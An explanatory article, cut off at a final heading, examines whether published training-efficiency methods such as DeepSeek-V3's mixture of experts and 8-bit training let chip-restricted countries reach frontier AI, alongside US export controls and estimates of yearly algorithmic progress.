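# Can published training methods let a country short of chips reach frontier AI without new hardware?

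## What does the claim say?

Developers train large AI models on clusters of specialised chips. The best chips are expensive and scarce, and buyers in some countries cannot legally get them. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation, and publish many of them. Some commentators conclude that a country short of chips can still reach the frontier (the capability of the best models at a given date) by applying this research on the hardware it already has. Others answer that data, engineering skill and access to large clusters still limit what such a country can achieve.

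The claim is about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### What it takes to train a model

A large language model consists mainly of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model predicts the next token, and software measures how far off the prediction was and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

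Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as making the prediction, which adds four. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the computation that relates each token to the others in a long passage. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. The rule is still used with these qualifications, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it in the same form.

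*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations for that training. A single chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about 47 years, while a thousand such chips would need 17 days if they shared the work perfectly. Developers therefore build clusters, in which fast links let thousands of chips exchange partial results while they work on one model.

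Chinchilla is also one of the clearest examples of what a published method can do. Its developers calculated that an earlier model, Gopher, was too big for the compute used to train it, and that a model a quarter of the size, trained on four times as many tokens, would do better. By the rule above, both models need the same compute to train. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher, and the finding became a rule of thumb of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Anyone who read the paper could adopt it without buying more chips, although they needed more text.

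### How researchers measure the saving

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the standard measure, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the number of times more compute the old method would need to match the new one:

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new

Here C_old and C_new are the training compute that the old and new methods need to reach the same performance. A method that halves the requirement has a gain of 2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, multiplies this gain by the training compute a developer actually uses and calls the product effective compute.

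Suppose a frontier model once took 10²⁵ operations to train, and a country's chips can supply only 10²⁴. New methods then reach the same capability with 10²⁴ operations. The gain is 10²⁵ / 10²⁴ = 10, so the country's effective compute is 10 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁵, and it can now train a model as capable as the older one. But a developer with enough chips for 10²⁵ operations can use the same published methods, which raise its effective compute to 10²⁶ and keep it ahead by a factor of ten.

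The size of a gain depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues studied techniques that developers apply after the main training run. One combination, further training on carefully cleaned data plus taking the model's most common answer out of many, was equivalent to using more than 6 times the compute on two science benchmarks and more than 2,000 times on two mathematics benchmarks. The estimate also depends on what is compared. For the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) from a statistical fit to many past models, while *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20 to 50 from the original translation experiments. The gain can also change with the size of the run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress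 in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function of compute instead of a single number.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The name is a little misleading, because the usual measurements also include gains from better data.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Better methods cut the training compute that a given capability requires. How much do they save each year, and do small budgets gain as much as large ones?
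2. The people who develop the methods publish them. How fast do the methods spread, and what do developers keep to themselves?
3. Anyone can apply what they read. Or do they also need data, engineering skill and the outputs of stronger models?
4. Therefore existing hardware is enough. Does that follow if rivals use the same methods, and if a developer needs a large cluster for more than the final training run?

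The claim's first step is plausible. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a model's benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run. A developer with few chips can do that much training if it already has a decent model.

The last line does not follow from the earlier ones. More efficient training at a given level of capability does not determine which level a country can reach, or how far the leaders will have advanced by then. Sanderson and colleagues, who ask whether language models would keep improving if computing power froze at its current level, conclude only that hardware restrictions cannot prevent all gains. This is a much weaker claim than that a restricted country can reach the frontier. Chatham House, in *AI export controls are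 not the best bargaining chip* (2026), likewise argues that progress depends less and less on raw computing power alone, which leaves open how much it still depends on it.

The claim is about copying published methods, but a different argument, about inventing new ones, often goes by the same name. Brookings made that argument in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which held that scarcity itself pushes Chinese engineers to invent efficient methods that their better-supplied rivals have no need to look for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) separates three ways for a developer with little compute to compete: inventing better methods, copying other people's, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. In Epoch AI's analysis, only invention offers a chance of overtaking the leaders, while copying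 and distillation mainly help a developer catch up.

### What publication can include

A published method is a technique that its developers have described openly enough for others to reimplement. They may release only a paper, which leaves readers to write the software and find the settings that make it work. If they also release their code, readers avoid much of that work.

Some developers also release a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. A country that runs someone else's open-weight model gets the capability the publisher chose to release without having to train it, but this doesn't mean the country could train such a model itself, let alone the next one.

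A published training method may or may not come with its training data. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms, though it calls the evidence uncertain. If so, a country that learns the algorithm from a paper but doesn't get the data would gain only part of the saving in compute.

### Three targets

"Reaching the frontier" can mean at least three things, and the case for published methods is much better for some than for others.

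The easiest goal is to reach a fixed level that the frontier passed earlier, as the country in the numerical example did. The compute this requires keeps falling as methods improve. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, makes this point by separating absolute from relative capability. He takes the reporting threshold in a US executive order of October 2023 as a rough marker of dangerous capability, and thinks that China might match that level within a few years through better algorithms, without advanced chips. Absolute capability matters for misuse because a model can be dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere.

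Keeping a constant lag is harder. The lag is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level, and it stays constant only if the follower's effective compute grows as fast as the leaders'. The leaders increase theirs by improving their methods and by adding chips. A country with a fixed stock of chips can only improve its methods.

Matching the frontier is harder still. The follower needs either as much training compute as the leader or something the leader lacks. If both sides benefit equally from the same methods, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap", as Epoch AI writes in *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

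A country can catch up with a rival's best models without matching its whole industry. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares a country with less computing power to a firm with fewer production lines, which can still make one flagship product but cannot make as many, or as cheaply. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China has access to enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which use roughly 100,000, despite a large overall disadvantage. It also projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. So a country might produce one frontier model and be unable to do so again two years later.

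### China and the chip controls

The claim could apply to any country, but the debate is mostly about China, which has capable developers, a very large research community and restricted access to the best chips. Hampton notes that China produces more machine-learning papers than any other country. The claim also depends on access to published methods, and the Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), lists research and open-source technology among the things that remained open to China while the United States restricted chips.

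The US controls began in October 2022. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, announced licence requirements for advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, the American chip designer, responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to stay within the rules. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the Bureau concluded that chips still on sale to China could train models almost as well as the best ones. In October 2023 it tightened the thresholds to cover them, and Nvidia released the H20, which has fewer processing cores. The controls of December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips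 depend on. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that Chinese firms had been able to acquire it in massive volumes until then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded the scheme in May. It also required a licence for the H20, then in August 2025 approved the chip's sale to China in return for 15% of the proceeds.

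### Three meanings of "without new hardware"

Read strictly, "without new hardware" means that a country trains only on the chips it holds on a given date, so every later improvement has to come from methods. China has not been in that position, because for much of the period since 2022 its companies could lawfully buy a reduced-performance version of Nvidia's chips.

More often, people use "without new hardware" to mean without leading foreign chips. A country in that situation can still add computing power every year by buying weaker imports or domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series. Smuggled chips, which Chatham House describes as reportedly widespread, add more. All of these chips are new hardware, even when they are worse than the ones the buyer wanted.

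"Without new hardware" can also mean without owning the chips at home. Brookings noted that a company does not need to possess a chip to compute with it. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they could apparently rent time on them in data centres abroad, at least until a US rule of November 2026 addressed the practice. Rented chips are still new hardware, even though they are in another country.

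Success under one of these conditions is weak evidence about the others. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that did much to popularize the claim, belongs under "no leading foreign chips" because its developers trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China after the first export controls.

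## What did DeepSeek-V3 achieve with fewer chips?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 as an open-weight model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates the model close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then two of the leading American models, and puts its training cost at $5.576 million. The wider public noticed a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, which was built by training V3 in step-by-step reasoning and essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. On 27 January 2025 the Nasdaq fell by more than 3%. Two days later Brookings argued that American chip controls might be speeding up China's progress instead of slowing it.

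### The training figures

DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and the chips were H800s, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. The main run took 2.664 million GPU-hours and finished in less than two months. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and the last stage, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, took 5,000. The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is the total GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

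DeepSeek-V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B, another open-weight model, which the American company Meta had released five months earlier. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama, about eleven times as many GPU-hours as for DeepSeek-V3. The ratio in operations is nearly the same when estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, using the counts from DeepSeek's report and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

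| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | up to 16,384 H100s |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |

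Llama's training took about 11.5 times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's. The two models trained on almost the same number of tokens, so nearly all of the gap comes from the number of parameters used per token (405 billion / 37 billion ≈ 10.9).

Dividing total operations by chip-hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second per chip for V3's main run and about 341 trillion for Llama's training. Meta's engineers report 380 to 430 trillion during Llama's main run, so the hours listed for Llama probably include interruptions or other work. By either measure, DeepSeek's chips were not appreciably faster than Meta's, and V3 took fewer chip-hours to train because it needed fewer operations.

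Using fewer operations improves efficiency only if the model is as good. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, DeepSeek reports 88.5 for V3 and Meta reports 88.6 for Llama. On the harder MMLU-Pro, V3 scores 75.9 and Llama 73.3. Each company ran its own tests, so the small differences mean little, but the models look roughly equal. That would make the compute-equivalent gain over Meta's recipe about 11, including any gain from better data.

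### How the methods work

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part relates a token to the tokens before it, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In a dense model such as Llama, every token passes through all the feed-forward parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In all but its first few layers, the feed-forward part consists of 256 small networks, called experts, and a shared part that processes every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then weights the outputs of those eight by their scores and adds them to the output of the shared part. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), each token uses about an eighteenth of the model.

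Routers tend to develop favourites. If a few experts get most of the tokens, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads during training, but a penalty strong enough to work also makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus, b, which the router adds to the expert's score, s:

chosen experts = the eight with the largest s + b

After each training step, the software lowers the bonus b for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects only which experts the router picks. The layer still weights their outputs by the score s, so balancing the load interferes less with what the model learns.

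Mixture of experts reduces calculation but not memory. All 671 billion parameters have to be stored, and one chip can hold only a small part of them. DeepSeek therefore spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and tokens had to travel between servers to reach the experts the router had picked. This travel took about as long as the calculation, so chips that alternated between the two would have spent about half their time waiting.

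DeepSeek's engineers dealt with the traffic between servers in two ways. They reduced it by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network between servers once for each server it needs, then moves over the faster links inside that server to the right chip. They also scheduled the remaining transfers to run during calculation, using a method called DualPipe. The model's layers are split into stages on different groups of chips, and DualPipe feeds batches of text in from both ends. While one batch's data is travelling, the chips calculate for another. This requires the cluster to store two copies of the parameters. To keep the transfers running, the engineers reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for communication and wrote some of the code in Nvidia's low-level instruction language.

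The third saving comes from shorter numbers. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and also reduces memory use. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values. Software normally rescales a large group of numbers so that the biggest one just fits, and a single outlier can then push many of the others towards zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 values its own scaling factor (for the parameters, each block of 128 by 128), so an outlier affected only the values in its own group.

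Another weakness of the H800 is that it keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this led to errors of nearly 2%. V3's software therefore moved the running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 terms. A few sensitive components, including the router and the attention calculation, stayed at higher precision. The engineers tried the scheme on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens each, and the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version.

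Multi-head latent attention mostly saves memory when the model is in use. To produce the next token, a language model needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. It stores these in a cache that grows with the length of the text. V3 compresses each token's keys and values into one short list, which it stores with a small record of the token's position, and works out the full keys and values when it needs them. This makes V3 cheaper to run, but it explains little of the saving in GPU-hours.

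### What had been published before

Most of the saving came from an older method, mixture of experts. Meta's paper cites a 2017 design, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points to Google's GShard, a translation model from 2020. The French company Mistral released an open-weight mixture of experts in late 2023. DeepSeek described its own version, with more and smaller experts, in January 2024, and introduced latent attention a few months later with DeepSeek-V2. It had also described the load-balancing bonus before V3 appeared.

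Researchers had published work on low-precision training since 2017, and Nvidia already offered 8-bit training software. DeepSeek added the finer scaling and the more precise sums, and it claims to be the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. DualPipe was a new schedule, but it borrowed the idea of splitting the backward pass, the step that works out how to adjust the parameters, from a 2023 method.

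A competitor in 2024 could have found the idea of sparse experts in published papers, but not all the engineering that made them run well on H800s. DeepSeek had to invent the rest, and its engineers built the training software from scratch. V3 is good evidence that published methods can save a lot of compute, but weaker evidence that reading the papers is enough, because the people who trained V3 had also written several of them.

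### Is Llama a fair comparison?

Meta says in its paper that it chose a standard dense design over mixture of experts to keep training stable, and it credits Llama's improvement mainly to better data and larger scale. Because Meta didn't use the main method for saving compute, the eleven-fold gap doesn't show that DeepSeek was eleven times as efficient as the leading American companies.

Those companies rarely publish their training compute, but Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If this means $20 to $50 million, V3's reported cost was lower by a factor of about four to nine. Llama's GPU-hours would cost about $62 million at the $2 rate DeepSeek assumed. These are large savings, but much smaller than the popular comparison of DeepSeek's $6 million with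 American companies' billions, which sets the cost of one training run against the budgets of whole companies.

DeepSeek says in its report that its cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Amodei repeats reports, which he says may be wrong, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. That is about 24 times the 2,048 H800s it used for V3. At the same price per chip, those H800s would have cost about $40 million to buy.

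The H800 was also a modern chip, from the same generation as the H100. It differs from the H100 mainly in having slower links between chips, and it has built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic. V3 therefore shows what good engineers can do with a slightly weakened version of a leading chip, but it is little evidence of what they could do with much older chips or with Chinese ones.

### Did V3 show that the controls had failed?

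Brookings wrote that if DeepSeek's cost figures were accurate, the controls could in some respects have the opposite of their intended effect. It also expected China to produce its own leading-edge chips eventually, and to have efficient methods ready for them when it did.

Amodei replied that V3 was roughly what anyone following the field should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two, so a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

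V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, since $45 million / 8 ≈ $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost less, V3 was slightly behind the trend, which is why he called it on-trend "at best".

Every input to this calculation comes from him. The fourfold rate is a guess (a 2020 paper from his team had suggested 1.68), the factor of two is his judgement of a competitor's product, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. He also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. Comparing V3 with Llama instead puts it far ahead of the trend. At fourfold a year, costs would fall by a factor of about 1.8 in the five months between the two models, but V3 used one-eleventh as many GPU-hours as Llama.

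So the disagreement depends largely on which American model represents the state of the art in 2024. Sonnet is the better choice, because a trend in best available practice should be measured from developers who used the main efficiency method, and Meta had chosen not to. But the number for Sonnet is harder to check. The conclusion that V3 was a strong result within a normal range of progress seems right to within a factor of two or three, and the data don't allow much more precision.

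Even a result far ahead of the trend would not settle whether the export controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that the 2022 rules allowed, and the US government had already restricted that chip in October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence that the first version of the rules was too loose. Amodei adds that the controls were meant to keep China from getting the millions of chips he expected later models to need, not a few tens of thousands. V3 doesn't show whether they can do that.

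### Did scarcity produce the efficiency?

The Brookings argument that scarcity pushes engineers towards efficiency is plausible, and V3's design does reflect the H800's limits. Meta trained Llama with tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations across the chips in a server and relies heavily on the fast links between them. Nvidia had slowed those links in the H800, which it made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek cut its memory use enough to train V3 without tensor parallelism.

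Other parts of the design fit the argument less well. Mixture of experts, which accounts for most of the saving, came from well-supplied research groups before the controls existed. It also increases traffic between chips, so it is an odd choice for engineers whose main handicap is slow links. A general shortage of chips would explain it better, but it is unclear how short DeepSeek was. Amodei guesses that if DeepSeek did have 50,000 chips, the major American companies had only two to three times as many. He concludes that the controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations.

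It is hard to attribute DeepSeek's overlapping of communication and calculation to chip restrictions. The technique mainly deals with traffic between servers, and DeepSeek's servers were connected at 400 gigabits a second, the same speed as in Meta's H100 clusters. A company with unrestricted chips training a model like V3 would have faced much the same bottleneck.

American engineers also seem to work hard on efficiency, even though they have plenty of chips. Meta's team rewrote Nvidia's communication software and tuned the layout of its training run to the network, reaching 38 to 43% of the chips' theoretical speed. Leading companies have reason to do this even when they can buy more chips, because any saving lets them train a better model for the same money. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that raise efficiency by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2, and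 occasionally 10.

A proper test would compare similar companies with and without restrictions, or the same company before and after them, but neither side offers such a comparison. The record supports only the claim that the controls influenced how DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work on their chips. This effort seems to have roughly made up for the H800's handicap, since V3's chips had about the same throughput as Llama's. That is a real achievement, but it falls well short of showing that scarcity gave China more efficient methods than its rivals had.

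### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes preview versions of two mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek's next major generation. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's and about a quarter as many as Llama's. DeepSeek was using more compute even though it had become more efficient.

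The smaller model, V4-Flash, is closer to a measurement of algorithmic progress. It uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. That took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter fewer than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base version still beats the base version of V3.2, an updated model of the same size as V3, on most benchmarks. V4-Flash does worse on some, including one of the coding tests and a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The developers credit better data as well as better architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms.

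Much of the new work in V4 reduces the computation and memory needed for long texts. Some layers merge the stored keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, then use only the most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens and use all the entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 needs, and 10% of the cache. These are savings in running the model, although they also help with training on long texts.

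DeepSeek adopted Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Other researchers had published it in 2024 and refined it in 2025. DeepSeek's engineers found that the model learned faster and more stably with Muon than with the method it replaced. They also stored the expert parameters as 4-bit numbers in the later stages of training, which saves memory on existing chips but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

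V4 continues the work on slow links by running the experts in small groups, so that one group can compute while the data for the next is still arriving. DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is then enough to support about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and it advises chip makers not to keep adding bandwidth beyond that ratio. If chips with modest links can train such models efficiently, restrictions on link speed alone will be less effective than they once were.

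The engineers tested this arrangement on Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and report that it ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that Huawei demonstrated support for running V4 on the day DeepSeek released it. Both results are about running a finished model, which is much less demanding than training one, so they don't establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese chips.

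## How much training compute do better methods save each year?

Amodei was guessing when he said that cost falls fourfold a year. Researchers have tried to measure the rate, and their central estimates range from just under threefold to about 60-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the compute used to train a frontier model would have to wait more than two years at the low rate, or about seven months at the high rate, before it could train an equally good model.

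There are two main ways to measure the rate. Both rely on models that companies have already released, not on controlled experiments.

### Following the cheapest model

The simpler way is to choose a score on some test and find the first model that reached it. The researcher then looks for later models that reached the same score with less compute than any model before them, plots compute against release date, and fits a line. With only two models the calculation is:

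yearly saving = (C_first / C_later)^(1 / years between them)

If one model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and another matched it two years later with 5 × 10²³, the compute required fell sixteenfold in two years, or fourfold a year.

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.68-fold efficiency gain each year, the rate Amodei's team once suggested.

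The estimated saving depends on the score chosen as the target. Early developers could have reached an easy score just by using more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. An early model might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard score, so better methods seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

### Fitting all the models at once

The other way is to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and date. In its simplest form:

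score = k × log₁₀(compute) + b

Here k is the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods, which rises over time.

Suppose a company trains a model in several sizes with the same methods, and the score rises by k = 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A year later, new models score 5 points more than the old ones did at the same compute. Gaining those 5 points with the old methods would have taken 10^(5/10) ≈ 3.2 times the compute, so the better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.2 in a year. If k were 5, the same gain would mean a tenfold saving, so a modest error in k changes the result a lot.

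*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares measuring algorithmic progress to measuring productivity. Economists measure productivity as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Algorithmic progress is likewise the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, so it includes gains from better data and from training on the test questions.

### The main estimates

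The most cited figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicts text in three standard collections. The compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to 3. This estimate covers only pre-training, the main run on large amounts of text.

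The interval looks too narrow. When Ho's team pooled the ten versions of their equation that predicted best, the halving time hardly changed, but its interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or 1.6× to 256× a year. They also tracked the least compute that newer models needed to match an older one, and got gains of 1.7×, 3.3× or 4.1× a year, depending on the older model. Extended over 2014 to 2023, their estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient, although no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

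Individual benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish between new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and places 179 models on it. It estimates the effect of compute on capability from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the sizes within a generation share the same methods and data. On this scale, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units and better methods add 0.30 a year, so better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 10^(0.30/0.39) ≈ 6 each year.

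That k comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4× a year, and the third gives 20×, for reasons the researchers could not identify. They put the overall range at 1× to 50×. The central figure also changes under other defensible choices. Using every model with known compute gives 2.7×, tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable gives 9×, and fitting a single regression gives 20×. When Ho and colleagues tracked the cheapest model instead, they found anything from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and called the method quite unreliable.

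Aaron Scher is less worried about it. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, he tracked the models released between 2023 and 2025 that needed the least training compute for their capability. He took compute figures from Epoch AI and capability scores from an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate trend line for every five points on the index. The median saving in training compute was 16× a year. An average using weights he chose was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

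In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that better methods save about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute and not just pre-training. This is his judgement of the existing studies, and he says it might change from one day to the next. As an example, he compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, which suggests a saving of 2× to 5× a year. He also gives a reason to doubt the 10× figure, which is that methods would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look different enough for that.

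| Source | Basis | Yearly saving | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit, k from three Llama generations | 6× | 1–50× (across generations) |
| Ho and colleagues | Cheapest model at each level | 10× (median) | 2–400× (across levels) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted) | 2–30,000× (across levels) |
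| Scher, overall view | Judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

Later publications mostly reuse these numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2× to 6×, taken from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 policy paper, gives 3× to 60×. Readers would reach very different conclusions about how long a limit on computing power stays effective, depending on which of the two they read.

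*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) combines the 2.7× estimate with evidence from prices. The price of reaching a fixed score with open-weight models falls about 3× a year, after an adjustment of about 1.3× for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the same two figures next to Amodei's guess of 4×. The agreement among the three is mildly reassuring at best, because the price figure is about running models, not training them, and a method such as DeepSeek's compressed cache can help much more with one than with the other.

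### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict text after pre-training. The later ones use science questions, mathematics and programming tasks, where post-training makes a big difference. Epoch AI puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10× on some of these tests, so a rate that includes such gains should be higher than 3×.

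Post-training is also the part researchers measure worst, because companies publish little about how much compute it uses. Scher's figures generally leave that compute out. He thinks it is below 10% of pre-training compute for the great majority of the models he studied, but he notes that some, such as xAI's Grok 4, used a lot. If post-training grows and estimates leave it out, they will understate the compute used to train newer models.

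Reasoning models also do more computation when they answer. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with 7.8 × 10²³, an elevenfold saving, or about 47× per year. However, the newer model got its scores by reasoning at length, producing about seven times as many tokens on the tests. The longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving, since the two base models, which had no reasoning training, perform about equally.

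### Too few models with known compute

Companies' secrecy about training compute most affects the method that tracks which model reached a given level with the least compute. Scher's line for models at the level of xAI's Grok 3 starts with Grok 3 itself. It would have started with OpenAI's o1, but there is no good compute figure for o1. If o1 took less compute than Grok 3, the compute needed to reach that level fell by less than the line shows.

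Estimates of the yearly saving can be absurdly high when the first model to reach a capability level arrived late or used compute wastefully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's level about a week after it with roughly a tenth of the compute, but training methods had not become ten times better in that week. The fitted saving at that level is about 30,000× a year. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. If that pace lasted a year, the saving would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

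Errors in the compute figures also push the rate up, because the method always picks the lowest figure. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× until he found mistakes in the entries for a few models. When a commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were unusually inefficient, Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The median is the better figure, since one unusual level can't move it far. The commenter thought the method unreliable but still forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year, not far from Scher's 20×.

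### Training for the test

Developers increasingly train models for the benchmarks that customers and journalists watch. If newer models were trained more for a test than older ones, their scores overstate how much better they are, and the measured saving is too high. Scher's index also gives weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools. Hardly anyone trained models for those tasks in 2023, so the older models look worse than they were at the work people then wanted from them.

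Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing models' capability scores on benchmarks that major developers report with their scores on benchmarks that developers don't report, using only tests from 2024 or later. Models did better on the reported ones by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. So training for the test probably inflates the estimates somewhat, but this comparison gives no sign that it accounts for most of the measured saving.

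### Whitfill's objection

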